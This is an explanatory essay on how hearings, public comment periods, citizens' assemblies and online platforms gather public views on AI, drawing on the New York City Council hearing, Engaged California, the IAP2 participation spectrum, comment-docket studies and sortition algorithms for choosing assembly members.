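# In-person hearings, citizens' assemblies and online deliberation as ways to learn what the public wants from AI

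## What are the main ways of asking the public about AI?

Governments and AI companies use three main methods to find out what the public wants from AI: legislative hearings, citizens' assemblies and online deliberation platforms. Hearings are by far the oldest method, and online platforms are the newest. Organisers used citizens' assemblies for subjects such as electoral reform and climate policy before using them for AI. People often raise practical questions, such as who should pay when an AI system does harm or what a company should have to disclose.

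At a legislative hearing, elected lawmakers take testimony from witnesses they have invited and often from anyone who signs up. The New York City Council's hearing on the risks of AI on 5 October 2026 ran for just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

Many public bodies also take written comments, which anyone may submit while officials prepare a rule or policy. In the United States, a 1946 law requires federal agencies to let the public comment before a final rule takes effect. Calls for comment can draw very few responses. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three governments' calls for comment on AI and counted 510 responses in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Individuals sent about three quarters of the American comments, and academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones.

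A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and adopt proposals. The organisers choose the members by lottery, a practice called sortition, and usually set quotas for traits such as age and sex so that the group resembles the population. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*; people often call the smaller ones citizens' juries. A recent Swiss assembly discussed AI. The format can vary. The Living Library lists five options, drawn up by the organisation Connected by Data, for bringing citizens from around the world into decisions on AI. They include a single global assembly, a series of dialogues in many places, and a process that relies on technology to gather people's views.

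An online deliberation platform is software that lets people exchange views on a public question, by text or video, and combines those views into an overall result. "Deliberation" means discussion in which people give reasons, listen to others' reasons and may change their minds. Examples include Pol.is, Decidim and deliberation.io. Their designers try to avoid the habits of social media. Enríquez and colleagues describe platforms that limit how often one person can comment, ask users to respond to others' views before adding their own, and display the spread of opinion so that users can see where they agree. The largest recent American online deliberation on AI is probably Engaged California, a state programme that opened to every Californian in May 2026 with questions about AI and work.

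### Four features behind "in person or online"

An organiser who wants to ask the public about AI can decide four things separately: where people meet, how they join, whether they discuss the question or only submit a view, and what the organiser has promised to do with the result. Sorting methods only into in-person and online lumps these choices together.

| Method | Where people meet | How they get in | What they do | What the organiser usually promises |
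|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | In a chamber, often with a video or phone option | By invitation or by signing up | Speak to lawmakers, who may ask questions | To hear the testimony before deciding |
| Written comment | They do not meet | Anyone may write in | Submit a view | To consider the comments |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually in person, sometimes online | By lottery, usually with quotas | Discuss, then adopt proposals | To receive the proposals, and often to reply |
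| Online deliberation platform | Online | Often open to all, sometimes by selection | Anything from a questionnaire to live discussion | Varies; often only to take the results into account |

In-person hearings can be open to everyone, as New York's are. Under the general rules in the New York City Council's *Hearing Testimony Registration*, anyone can testify in person without registering beforehand. The council also takes testimony by Zoom or telephone, and in writing for up to 72 hours after a hearing closes. Someone who testifies by phone takes part "online" in a loose sense, but under the same open rule as someone who testifies in person.

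California, by contrast, began with an open online process and then added a selected group. The first phase, a questionnaire that any resident could answer, ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Small discussion groups followed, for which the state planned to select a smaller number of people who reflected its workforce, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). An organiser could also fill online groups by lottery, since names can be drawn the same way wherever people meet.

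People who choose to take part may differ from those who do not, a problem known as self-selection. If organisers pick only from people who have already come forward, a warehouse worker who never heard of the programme has no chance of a place. Quotas can make a group match the workforce by age or occupation, but they cannot easily make it match in how much its members care about AI. A lottery that starts from the whole population reduces self-selection but does not remove it, since people can decline the invitation.

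Australia used several formats in a single consultation. Its industry department took written comments and held four in-person roundtables with 59 participants, four virtual roundtables with 81, and a virtual town hall with 345. Aaronson and Moreno could not find out whether the virtual sessions brought in different kinds of people or just more of them, because the government released no details about the participants.

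The third feature, discussion, probably matters as much as the first two. A witness at a hearing talks to lawmakers, and a person who sends a comment addresses an official who may or may not read it closely. Neither has to answer a neighbour who disagrees. Enríquez and colleagues say that comment periods produce little real exchange, and that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and skill in speaking. Assemblies are better for discussion, but they stay small because they need facilitators, careful sampling and usually a venue. Enríquez and colleagues describe the choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They think AI tools can ease this trade-off by summarising thousands of contributions, translating between languages and moderating discussion at low cost. They are arguing for these tools, but they also question whether the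 tools would preserve minority views.

New York's hearing and California's questionnaire are hard to compare because they differed in where people took part, whether anyone came by invitation, whom they addressed and what the organiser had offered them. If New Yorkers and Californians turn out to want different things from AI, taking part online rather than in person is only one possible explanation. A fair test of meeting in person would keep the question and the other three features the same.

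### What the organiser promises

The fourth feature is the easiest to overlook, because organisers tend to announce it in warm and general terms. The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body known as IAP2, publishes a scale that helps to pin it down. Planners have used the scale for more than 20 years. It has five steps, and IAP2 (2022) pairs each with a goal and a promise:

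| Step | The organiser's goal | The promise to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information about the problem and the options | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Get their feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge their concerns and report how their input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with them throughout, so that their concerns get steady consideration | To make the options reflect those concerns, and report how their input influenced the decision |
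| Collaborate | Make them partners in each part of the decision, including the choice of a preferred solution | To seek their advice and build it into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to them | To carry out what they decide |

The biggest step is from "collaborate" to "empower", because the organiser keeps the final say at every level before "empower". A binding referendum would count as empowerment, but neither New York's council nor California's government has offered anything comparable on AI.

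Engaged California is consultation on IAP2's scale, perhaps with some involvement in the discussion groups. Its publicity suggests the upper half of the scale, with Governor Gavin Newsom speaking of making people "participants in decision-making and state policy", but the California Governor's Office committed only to using the feedback "to inform and guide state policy leaders" and delivering a report of the findings. The report came out in October, and the announcement, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), repeats that the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions". The program may even fall a little short of consultation, because IAP2's promise for that level includes an account of how the public's input influenced the decision, which a report of what people said does not provide.

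Who makes the promise also matters. New York's council members can vote on a bill after hearing testimony about it. The state agencies that run Engaged California are part of the executive branch and cannot pass laws, so even if they made a firm promise, the legislature could do something else.

Governments that consult the public make only a modest promise, but they still find it hard to keep. Aaronson and Moreno used the IAP2 scale to classify the three countries' calls for comment. They concluded that officials there did not respond to what they heard or create any feedback loop. People who commented therefore had no good way to learn whether their comments had made a difference.

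An organiser need not always aim for the top step. IAP2's Australasian branch says that different levels are legitimate in different cases, depending on the goals, time, resources and how much concern the decision arouses. Consulting people on a narrow technical standard is reasonable. Problems arise when the invitation suggests partnership but the organiser only meant to consult. The scale offers little help with this because, as Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* points out, it describes participation only at its most constructive and leaves out what happens when an organiser breaks a promise.

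IAP2 has been revising the scale. Its survey on the proposals closed on 17 June 2026 (IAP2, 2026), and a working group sent its final recommendations to the international body in late July. Under these recommendations, "inform" would no longer count as a level of participation, because one-way communication gives people no influence over a decision. The other four steps would get plainer names: providing input, exploring together, designing together and delegating authority. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, describes two questions at the centre of the new version: how much influence the public has, and what decision makers commit to in return. Both are worth asking about any of the AI processes, whichever version of the scale is adopted.

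### Laws about AI and the behaviour of a model

The public may be asked to help settle two different things. One is law and policy, meaning what AI companies must do, what they may not do, and who is responsible for the damage. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) lists New York bills of this kind, which would make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval of AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines when companies break the law. The three themes with the most support in California were also about policy: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting residents and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely.

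The other issue is how a particular model should behave when someone asks it a question. A legislature could adopt every proposal above while barely changing that behavior.

Developers make a chatbot in roughly two stages. They first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. At this stage the model might continue a question with a useful answer, an insult, or instructions for something dangerous. The developer then has people or other models judge its answers, and adjusts the model so that answers of the preferred kind become more likely. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of answer to prefer. A model constitution sets out the developer's decision in writing, as a set of principles used to train the model's behaviour. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec.

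Some of the document's contents are easy to decide, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help a stranger build a bomb, but others are hard. Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong. The model could take a side, lay out the main positions or decline to discuss it, and reasonable people will object to each. Or suppose an adult asks about the risks of a drug that they plainly intend to take. A frank answer respects the person's freedom and may prevent an overdose, but it may also encourage someone who was wavering. Engineering skill does not settle such cases. A developer cannot avoid them by leaving the subject out of the document, because the model will still respond in some way when a user asks. Its response will then depend on the text it learned from and the habits of whoever judged its answers, and outsiders will have no written rule to criticise.

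The two kinds of decision call for different kinds of input. "Companies should pay for the harm they cause" is a usable instruction to a lawmaker but gives a model almost no guidance on how to answer the question on abortion. The decision-makers also differ. A city council answers to voters within its borders, and its rules can bind every company that operates there. A constitution covers only one developer's models, and does so imperfectly, since training does not guarantee that a model will follow the text. Yet the same model may serve people in well over a hundred countries, most of whom have no vote over the company or the government that regulates it, so the company must first decide which people to consult.

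The two decisions sometimes overlap. For example, one participant in Engaged California suggested that companies should test models for bias before releasing them. A legislature could require developers to do this, but someone would still have to decide which answers count as biased.

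## Who is heard at a legislative hearing on AI?

At a hearing on AI, the people the chair has invited get most of the attention. They speak early, and lawmakers question them at length. Members of the public can often speak too, but usually late in the day and for a few minutes each.

The New York City Council's hearing of 5 October 2026 was bigger than most. The council sat as a Committee of the Whole, in which every member can take part. EPIC (2026), a national privacy group, called such hearings rare. BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director testified, counted 830 speaking turns and 106 speakers, including council members, so there were fewer than 106 witnesses. At a hearing of any size, someone has to choose the subject, invite witnesses, decide their order, limit the time and keep a record, and each decision helps some people more than others.

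### The subject and the guest list

The council titled its hearing "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence". A teacher could have signed up to say that AI had helped her pupils, but her testimony would have been off topic. The committee's briefing paper is dated 2 October, so council members had a written account of the subject three days before anyone testified.

Many local bodies also set aside time for public comments outside hearings. *PublicSpeak* (2025), which develops software for finding residents' remarks in records of local meetings, treats these comments separately from remarks at hearings. Some cities limit them to items on the agenda, but according to *PublicSpeak* they are generally less restricted than remarks at hearings and give a better view of what concerns the public. A hearing is therefore a poor way to discover concerns that no lawmaker has thought of.

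*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists eleven expected witnesses. Four were from AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three were former employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI who had become critics of the industry. The other four were city officials responsible for technology, cybersecurity, consumer and worker protection, and emergencies. The list included no union officials, teachers or patients.

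Such a list makes sense because a former engineer might be able to tell the council how carefully a company tested a model before releasing it, which a resident of Queens cannot do. The drawback is that the industry's defenders and its best-known critics had worked for the same few companies. They disagreed sharply, but about questions that people inside those companies find important.

Before the hearing, the Tech Action Working Group of the Democratic Socialists of America published *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to testify. In it, the group objected that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had invited the chief executives of big AI companies and so given them a prominent platform to say how their own technology should be regulated. The companies sent policy and safety staff instead. The objection still applies in part, since a company's policy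 director is there to present the company's case.

Lawmakers can also compel reluctant witnesses to testify. The council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 28 September, but a spokesperson for Menin told Chen that the company would probably not send anyone on 5 October. The council then asked a state judge to enforce the subpoena. Langston (2026) reported in *This week in NYC's #CivicTech* that SpaceXAI agreed to testify before the technology committee on 16 October. The four companies that attended on 5 October answered questions under oath, according to EPIC. Citizens' assemblies and online platforms can invite a company to explain itself, but they normally cannot compel it to.

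### Who speaks first

The former AI company employees opened the New York hearing, and the company representatives also appeared early enough for that afternoon's news. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, questioned the company representatives and made a statement. He asked which safeguard they would resist hardest, implying that lawmakers should aim for that one (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). His prepared statement begins "Good morning", which suggests that he also expected to speak early.

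EPIC's lawyer waited longer. The group's link to her testimony opens the hearing video almost nine hours in. She was representing a national organisation, so she was presumably at work. The same wait would have been much harder on someone who had taken a day off from a shop or a hospital.

People who speak late are also left out of the news coverage. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News is timestamped 2:45 p.m. and was last updated shortly before 4:30 p.m., before EPIC's lawyer or anyone after her spoke. It quotes a former Anthropic engineer, an OpenAI representative and the speaker of the council. Its readers would have learned what insiders thought of AI but very little about what other New Yorkers thought.

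A small hearing can have the same order. The council's technology committee held one on AI in October 2024 that lasted about two and a quarter hours. The city technology office began testifying just over seven minutes in, according to citymeetings.nyc (2024), a site that publishes annotated records of council meetings. A member of the public who wanted the council to add two seats for AI representatives was finishing at about two hours and one minute (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Christopher Leon Johnson on artificial intelligence in city agencies*, 2024). The New York Civil Liberties Union, which opposed three of the bills under discussion, followed at two hours and seven minutes (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz*, 2024). So detailed criticism of the bills came near the end, when little time was left to discuss it.

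The chair chooses this order, and other chairs have chosen differently. In January 2026, the New York State Senate's technology committee held a hearing on a bill called the New York AI Act. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired it, put labour representatives first because, according to *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026), the committee regarded workers as essential partners in deciding how to use AI responsibly. Five more panels followed. The page counts below, taken from the report's table of contents, show roughly how much of the written account each panel takes up.

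| Order | Panel | Pages in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labour representatives | 5 |
| 2 | Industry representatives | 9 |
| 3 | Organisations that use AI | 8 |
| 4 | Academics and service providers | 10 |
| 5 | Advocates | 7 |
| 6 | Community representatives | 6 |

Labour spoke first. Its chapter is the shortest, partly because its panel had two witnesses while industry's had four. Community representatives spoke last, though they were perhaps the closest to ordinary members of the public.

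The panels relied heavily on people who spoke for others. Two labour witnesses represented almost 300,000 workers between them. One spoke for a district of the Communications Workers of America with 145,000 members, and the other for DC 37, a union with 150,000. They passed on what members had told them, including call-centre staff who found it stressful to have software assess their tone of voice. A union can gather hundreds of such accounts and see what they have in common, which a single worker cannot. But it also has its own priorities. One of these witnesses wanted employers to have to bargain with unions before using AI in high-risk workplace settings, and the call-centre staff might have asked for something else.

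Industry was represented in much the same way. The four witnesses on the industry panel came from three technology trade groups and an association of human resources professionals. One of the groups, Tech:NYC, represents 550 companies. A small firm that disagreed with its trade group would have needed its own seat.

### Time limits and questions

Chairs limit public testimony because hearings have to end. At a July 2026 hearing in Queens held by COGE (2026), a commission considering changes to New York City's charter, the chair heard a council member first and then called members of the public in pairs, giving each person three minutes. The chair asked them to start with their recommendations and hoped to hear everyone by 8 p.m. Councils often run the public part of a hearing in a similar way, though COGE is not a legislature and this hearing was not about AI.

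A three-minute speaking slot allows about 400 words, which suits someone who has testified before and knows which clause of a bill to attack. In 2024, the Civil Liberties Union's witness stated the group's position on three bills and referred the council to its written testimony for detailed recommendations. A resident without a written submission has to fit the whole story into the slot, and may need two minutes to explain how an algorithm cut off someone's benefits before making their point.

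According to BetaNYC's figures, 106 speakers shared ten hours and eight minutes in October, an average of a little under six minutes each. They took 830 turns, nearly eight per speaker, and each turn lasted about 44 seconds on average. A witness who reads a statement and leaves takes only one or two turns, so most of the 830 must have come from exchanges between council members and the witnesses they chose to question. The other witnesses spoke for less time than the average suggests.

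Being questioned helps a witness by giving them more time and showing them what lawmakers have misunderstood, but it can also be unpleasant. Menin asked the company representatives to put a number on the worst-case risk from AI, and called the OpenAI representative's answer "flippant at best". The industry panel at the Senate hearing ran longest and had the liveliest discussion, but much of that was senators challenging the witnesses. Senator John Liu asked why an industry would object to a bill that mainly required it to be open about its systems. He also asked how employers would prevent bias when AI narrows a pool of applicants before any human looks at it. According to Gonzalez's report, neither question got a direct answer.

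Talking time is therefore a poor measure of influence on its own, though it does measure whose arguments lawmakers examined. If companies spoke for three hours and unions for one, the companies might have persuaded the lawmakers or annoyed them. Similarly, lawmakers may ask a witness no questions because the testimony persuaded them or because they weren't paying attention.

### Who signs up

Organisations recruit witnesses for the open part of a hearing, even though it looks spontaneous. The DSA Tech Action Working Group's guide covers each step of testifying, from selecting the right hearing on the council's website to uploading the testimony. The group aimed to submit testimony "in large numbers" and invited people to attend with its members. It listed possible topics, from facial recognition and electricity bills to AI in schools, and told readers that they did not need to be experts.

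This makes the testimony harder to interpret. If fifteen witnesses mention electricity bills, a council member cannot tell whether they all had the same worry or had read the same list. But companies have staff who keep track of hearings, while a tenant with a high electricity bill may not know that the council is holding one or that she may speak at it. A campaign can narrow that gap, and this one encouraged people to talk about their own experience rather than just repeat a form letter.

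The guide also warned that testifying required some personal information, which would become part of the public record. For people who did not want that, the group offered to try to add their thoughts to someone else's testimony. This matters when the subject includes police and immigration surveillance, because the people with the most to say may have the best reason to stay off the record. Menin had meanwhile encouraged current and former employees of AI companies to come forward with information "either on the record or confidentially", but residents who testified in the usual way could not do so confidentially.

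The best-known evidence on who speaks at local meetings comes from housing. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns to identify residents who had commented on proposed housing. They matched these speakers to the state's voter file and compared them with other registered voters. Older people, men, long-time residents, homeowners and people who vote in local elections were all more likely to speak. Only about 15 per cent of the speakers supported the new housing and more than 60 per cent opposed it, far more than in the general public.

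Some of this would not carry over to AI. A homeowner who objects to a block of flats lives next door to the site, but most questions about AI are not tied to a particular place, although a proposed data centre is. A socialist group recruiting in New York will also bring different people to a hearing than a suburban zoning board does. But part of the Massachusetts pattern surely comes from who has a free evening, who is used to public meetings and who hears about them in time, and these would affect a hearing on AI as well. Speakers in the study differed from their neighbours in their opinions as well as their age, so counting witnesses for and against a bill is a bad way to estimate what the public thinks of it.

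### The record

People who miss a hearing need its record to find out what was said. New York's record is unusually good. BetaNYC publishes the transcript with timings for every turn, along with 45 files of official documents. The plain text runs to roughly 90,000 words, about the length of a novel. Readers could find the last witness as easily as the first, but few will read that far, and the rest will depend on someone's summary.

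The person who writes the summary of a hearing may have a stake in it. Gonzalez chaired the Senate hearing, explained and defended the bill to critical witnesses, and then issued the report. She describes the objections from the industry panel in some detail, including the cost of audits and the shortage of qualified auditors. She also writes that witnesses seemed to contradict themselves by arguing both that existing state law was adequate and that regulation by individual states could not work. That criticism may be fair, but an industry lobbyist would have summarized the testimony differently, for example by saying that existing anti-discrimination law covers the harm and that any new rules should be national. Gonzalez links to the full video and all the written testimony, so readers can check her account.

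Rules on format also affect who is heard. The New York City Council accepts written testimony in common file formats but will not play recorded video from members of the public, according to its *Live Stream Hearings*. People may include links to videos in their written testimony if they also supply a transcript. Meeting these requirements is harder for someone who filmed their problem on a phone because they do not write well than for an organisation with an office.

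### Taking the hearing on the road

Hearings usually happen in the capital, or at City Hall, so people who live nearby have an advantage. A regional hearing is an attempt to reduce it. A Wisconsin study committee on AI met five times in 2024, and held the first four meetings away from the State Capitol. The Wisconsin Legislature lists the sites and subjects:

| Date in 2024 | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
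| 24 July | Waukesha County Technical College | The workforce |
| 29 August | Bellin College | Healthcare |
| 11 September | Marathon County Courthouse | Criminal justice |
| 15 October | University of Wisconsin–Stout | Ethics and privacy |
| 5 December | State Capitol | Wrap-up |

The committee matched each hearing's subject to its host. It discussed jobs at a college that trains people for them, healthcare at a college for nurses and other health workers, and criminal justice in a courthouse. This is a sensible way to find people who know how AI affects a particular kind of work and who might not have driven to Madison on a weekday.

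Assigning one subject to each place is less suited to hearing what a region thinks. A nurse in Waukesha who wanted to talk about AI in hospitals would have had to go to Green Bay, more than a hundred miles away, or raise it at a meeting about the workforce. A hearing in a courthouse may also attract lawyers and police officers more readily than people who have stood trial there.

The legislature's list doesn't name the witnesses, so it doesn't show whether the travel brought in different people. Moving a meeting changes who can easily attend, but not whom the committee invites. If the committee flew the same experts from town to town, it heard nobody new, even if the audience was local. To find out, someone would need to compare the home towns and occupations of witnesses at the four regional meetings with those at the Capitol, and separate invited witnesses from those who came on their own.

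### Do written comments widen the circle?

Written comments reach some people whom hearings miss, because submitting one takes no travel or waiting and there is no three-minute speaking limit. But the number of these people is small, and the short comments of ordinary people are easy to discard.

The three calls for comment that Aaronson and Moreno compared drew few responses. The American call brought in about one comment for every million residents, and the Colombian call brought in fewer comments than New York's hearing had speakers. Aaronson and Moreno partly blame the three governments for not advertising their calls widely. They also say people who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital. Their breakdown of who responded follows. Australia published only 447 of its 510 submissions.

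| Who responded | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Firms or private sector | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Business associations | 30 | 9 | – |
| Universities, think tanks and researchers | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profit groups | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Government | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The American and Colombian counts of individual commenters are hard to compare because the two governments asked for different information. Colombia used a form for individuals that asked about their ethnicity, sex, disabilities and field of work. Aaronson and Moreno then sorted these people by sector, so a Colombian lecturer writing on her own behalf appears to count as "academia", while a lecturer in Ohio who sent the American government a personal comment could count as an individual. The true gap between ordinary Americans and ordinary Colombians is therefore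 probably smaller than 241 to 1, although nearly 80 per cent of the Colombians did list education, research and innovation among their areas of expertise.

The subjects differed as well. The American government asked about open model weights, meaning AI models that anyone can download and modify, a subject that excites programmers. About a third of the individuals who commented gave no name, and these anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. They did not represent organisations, but they were hardly a cross-section of the public.

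A larger American study suggests that few comments from such people may remain once comments are screened for substance. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments, an average of about 340 per request, on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. All 40 had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The researchers then dropped attachments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found such comments unlikely to be substantive. This removed 10,452 comments, 8,327 of them from individuals. After they removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files that software could not read, 2,664 comments were left.

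Their filter was reasonable for a study of the sources that commenters cite, but it mostly leaves out ordinary people who submit only a paragraph. Tran and colleagues note that personal stories and moral arguments are also evidence. A comment such as "The hiring software rejected me in four seconds" cites no source and would not fill two pages, but a regulator might want to know about it.

Regulators may apply a similar filter. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Anyone can submit a comment, but organizations with research staff can more easily provide what these officials valued.

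### Do companies flood regulators with information?

If technical material matters most, companies should have a large advantage. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warns of "information capture," in which firms that can afford it submit so much technical information that they gain control of the decision, because neither the regulator nor anyone else has the time or expertise to check it all. AI seems to fit this description well, since the companies have the models, the data and the computers, and officials often have to ask them how their products work.

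Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and sorted commenters into six groups: individuals, businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society groups, universities and government bodies. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses offered less evidence overall. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

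This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but I don't think it clears the companies. Comparing comments "of the same length" removes the advantage Wagner was worried about, which is volume. A company that sends sixty pages when a charity sends six may cite fewer sources per page and still overwhelm the regulator.

Citations are also an incomplete measure of information. When a company describes how its own model behaves, there may be no published source to cite, and the regulator may have no way to check the description. A firm that leaves the technical argument to its trade association appears in a different category from the association. Companies can also talk to officials outside the comment process. Tran and colleagues included the word "alone" in their claim for this reason.

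Studies of subjects other than AI have found a clearer advantage for companies. Tran and colleagues review work by Susan Webb Yackee and others showing that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Agencies may do this to protect themselves in court, so an agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence that the comment changed anyone's mind.

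The largest collection of American public comments, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), covers every kind of regulation. It contains 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The commenters include companies, advocacy groups, law firms, labour unions and individuals, a wider range than any hearing could accommodate, and about 30 per cent bring specialised knowledge. However, the total is misleading because 30.6 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission. It received about 25 million in one 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, many of them from mass campaigns.

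Copies of a letter do not seem to get much attention. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18 per cent of all comments to an agency response. When they counted each group of near-identical comments once, the share was between 27 and 87 per cent, depending on the agency. A person with something particular to say is probably better off writing it in their own words than signing a template.

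Chatbots could make that easier for people who lack the time or confidence to write, but they may change what gets said. Spangher and colleagues had language models comment on proposed rules and compared the results with people's comments. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched the human comments, and the models' feedback was more general, with fewer citations and less personal experience. The output of most of the models agreed most with the government, on up to 68 per cent of its claims, and least with labour unions, on as little as 26 per cent. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not fix this. A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot to draft a comment may therefore need to check that the draft makes the worker's own argument.

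## How does a citizens' assembly on AI choose its members and reach proposals?

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly on AI by lottery, usually in two stages. They invite people at random, then draw the members from those who accept. Over several days, the members write proposals in small groups and usually adopt them by vote. The organisers still decide a great deal, including which traits of the population the group should match, what question it answers and which experts it hears.

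### The two lotteries

In the first lottery, organisers pick thousands of people at random and write to them. Those who agree to take part form a pool of volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that usually only 2 to 5 per cent respond. The volunteers are not typical of the population. University graduates, for example, accept more often than other people.

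In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers must choose which towns to recruit from before they can draw names at random. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers methods for making that choice and tests them on data from a German assembly on nutrition.

The second lottery corrects some of the imbalance among the volunteers. Organisers set quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers of seats for each group, and draw a set of members that meets all of them. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 40 seats, 60 of the volunteers have no degree, and half the seats are reserved for people without one. Each non-graduate then has about a 33 per cent chance of a seat (20 in 60), and each graduate has about an 8 per cent chance (20 in 240). Without the quota, everyone would have about a 13 per cent chance, and the assembly would have about 32 graduates and 8 non-graduates.

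Graduates and non-graduates can have the same chance of a seat if we count from the first lottery, even though the quota seems unfair to graduates. Suppose the organisers sent 10,000 letters, half of them to graduates. Each half leads to 20 seats, so every letter has a 0.4 per cent chance of leading to one. The quota makes up for fewer non-graduates accepting. It also gives volunteers a reason to lie, since a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise their chance from 8 per cent to 33 per cent.

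With a single quota, organisers could hold two separate draws. Selection for real assemblies is harder because one person can count towards several quotas, such as those for over-60s, women and graduates. The ten assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had between four and eight quota categories. The software that many organisers used before 2021 picked members one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a group that met the quotas, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

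The volunteers who had almost no chance of being chosen tended to have several traits that were more common in the pool than the organisers wanted. Suppose half of the 300 volunteers are over 60, but the organisers want only a quarter of the members to be. The pool then has twice the desired share of over-60s. If it also has 1.6 times the desired share of graduates, a graduate over 60 gets a score of 3.2, the product of the two ratios. Flanigan and colleagues calculated this kind of score for volunteers in all ten assemblies and found that people with high scores had low chances under the older software.

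People with the lowest chance of being chosen from the volunteers could not make up for it by volunteering more often. The average volunteer was typically more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as the least likely volunteer, and when 2 to 5 per cent of people accept an invitation, no group can accept 100 times as often as average.

Their own algorithm, Leximin, gives a probability to each panel, meaning a complete set of members that meets the quotas. A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. Leximin starts with a few panels and sets their probabilities so that the lowest individual chance is as high as possible. It then looks for another panel that would raise that chance further, adds it and recalculates. When no such panel remains, the lowest chance is as high as the quotas allow. Leximin then raises the second-lowest chance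 in the same way, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel at random using the resulting probabilities.

In the example with one quota, Leximin would give every graduate an 8 per cent chance, because there are 240 graduates for 20 seats and no method can do better for all of them. Leximin helps when quotas overlap. In the assembly with the most volunteers, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 per cent. The older software gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while the lowest chance under Leximin was 2.6 per cent.

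Leximin can also make the draw easier to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers helped the organisers turn the result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered from 000 to 999. Lottery machines then picked the three digits of the chosen panel in a live draw. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, so someone on 47 could see that they had a 4.7 per cent chance of being chosen.

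There is more than one reasonable idea of a fair draw. An alternative called Minimax keeps the highest chance of selection as low as possible, so people gain less by lying about a trait. But according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), it often leaves many people with no chance of selection.

Leximin and similar algorithms are now widely used, but they choose among only a few possible panels, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). Two volunteers may therefore almost always be selected together, or almost never. De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of selection. This is like drawing 40 names from a hat, and redrawing until the names meet the quotas, but their software finds a panel far faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real cases. Volunteers' individual chances of selection are less equal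 than under Leximin but more equal than under the older software. A second version lets organisers fix these individual chances first.

### What quotas cannot correct

Quotas only cover the traits that organisers choose, and they can miss combinations of those traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that an assembly can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women.

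Interest in the subject is a bigger problem for an assembly on AI. In the example above, 60 of the 5,000 non-graduates who received a letter volunteered. The draw fills all 20 non-graduate seats, but only from the 1.2 per cent who wanted to spend several days talking about AI. People who find the subject dull or intimidating probably threw the letter away, and even a better algorithm can't select people who didn't volunteer.

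Acceptance rates for real assemblies on AI are also low. For the French-speaking Swiss assembly of November 2025, organisers wrote to 7,000 people and found 177 who were willing and available, or 2.5 per cent, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rate was higher for a Belgian panel in 2024, where 16,200 invitations led to 1,170 enrolments, or 7.2 per cent, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

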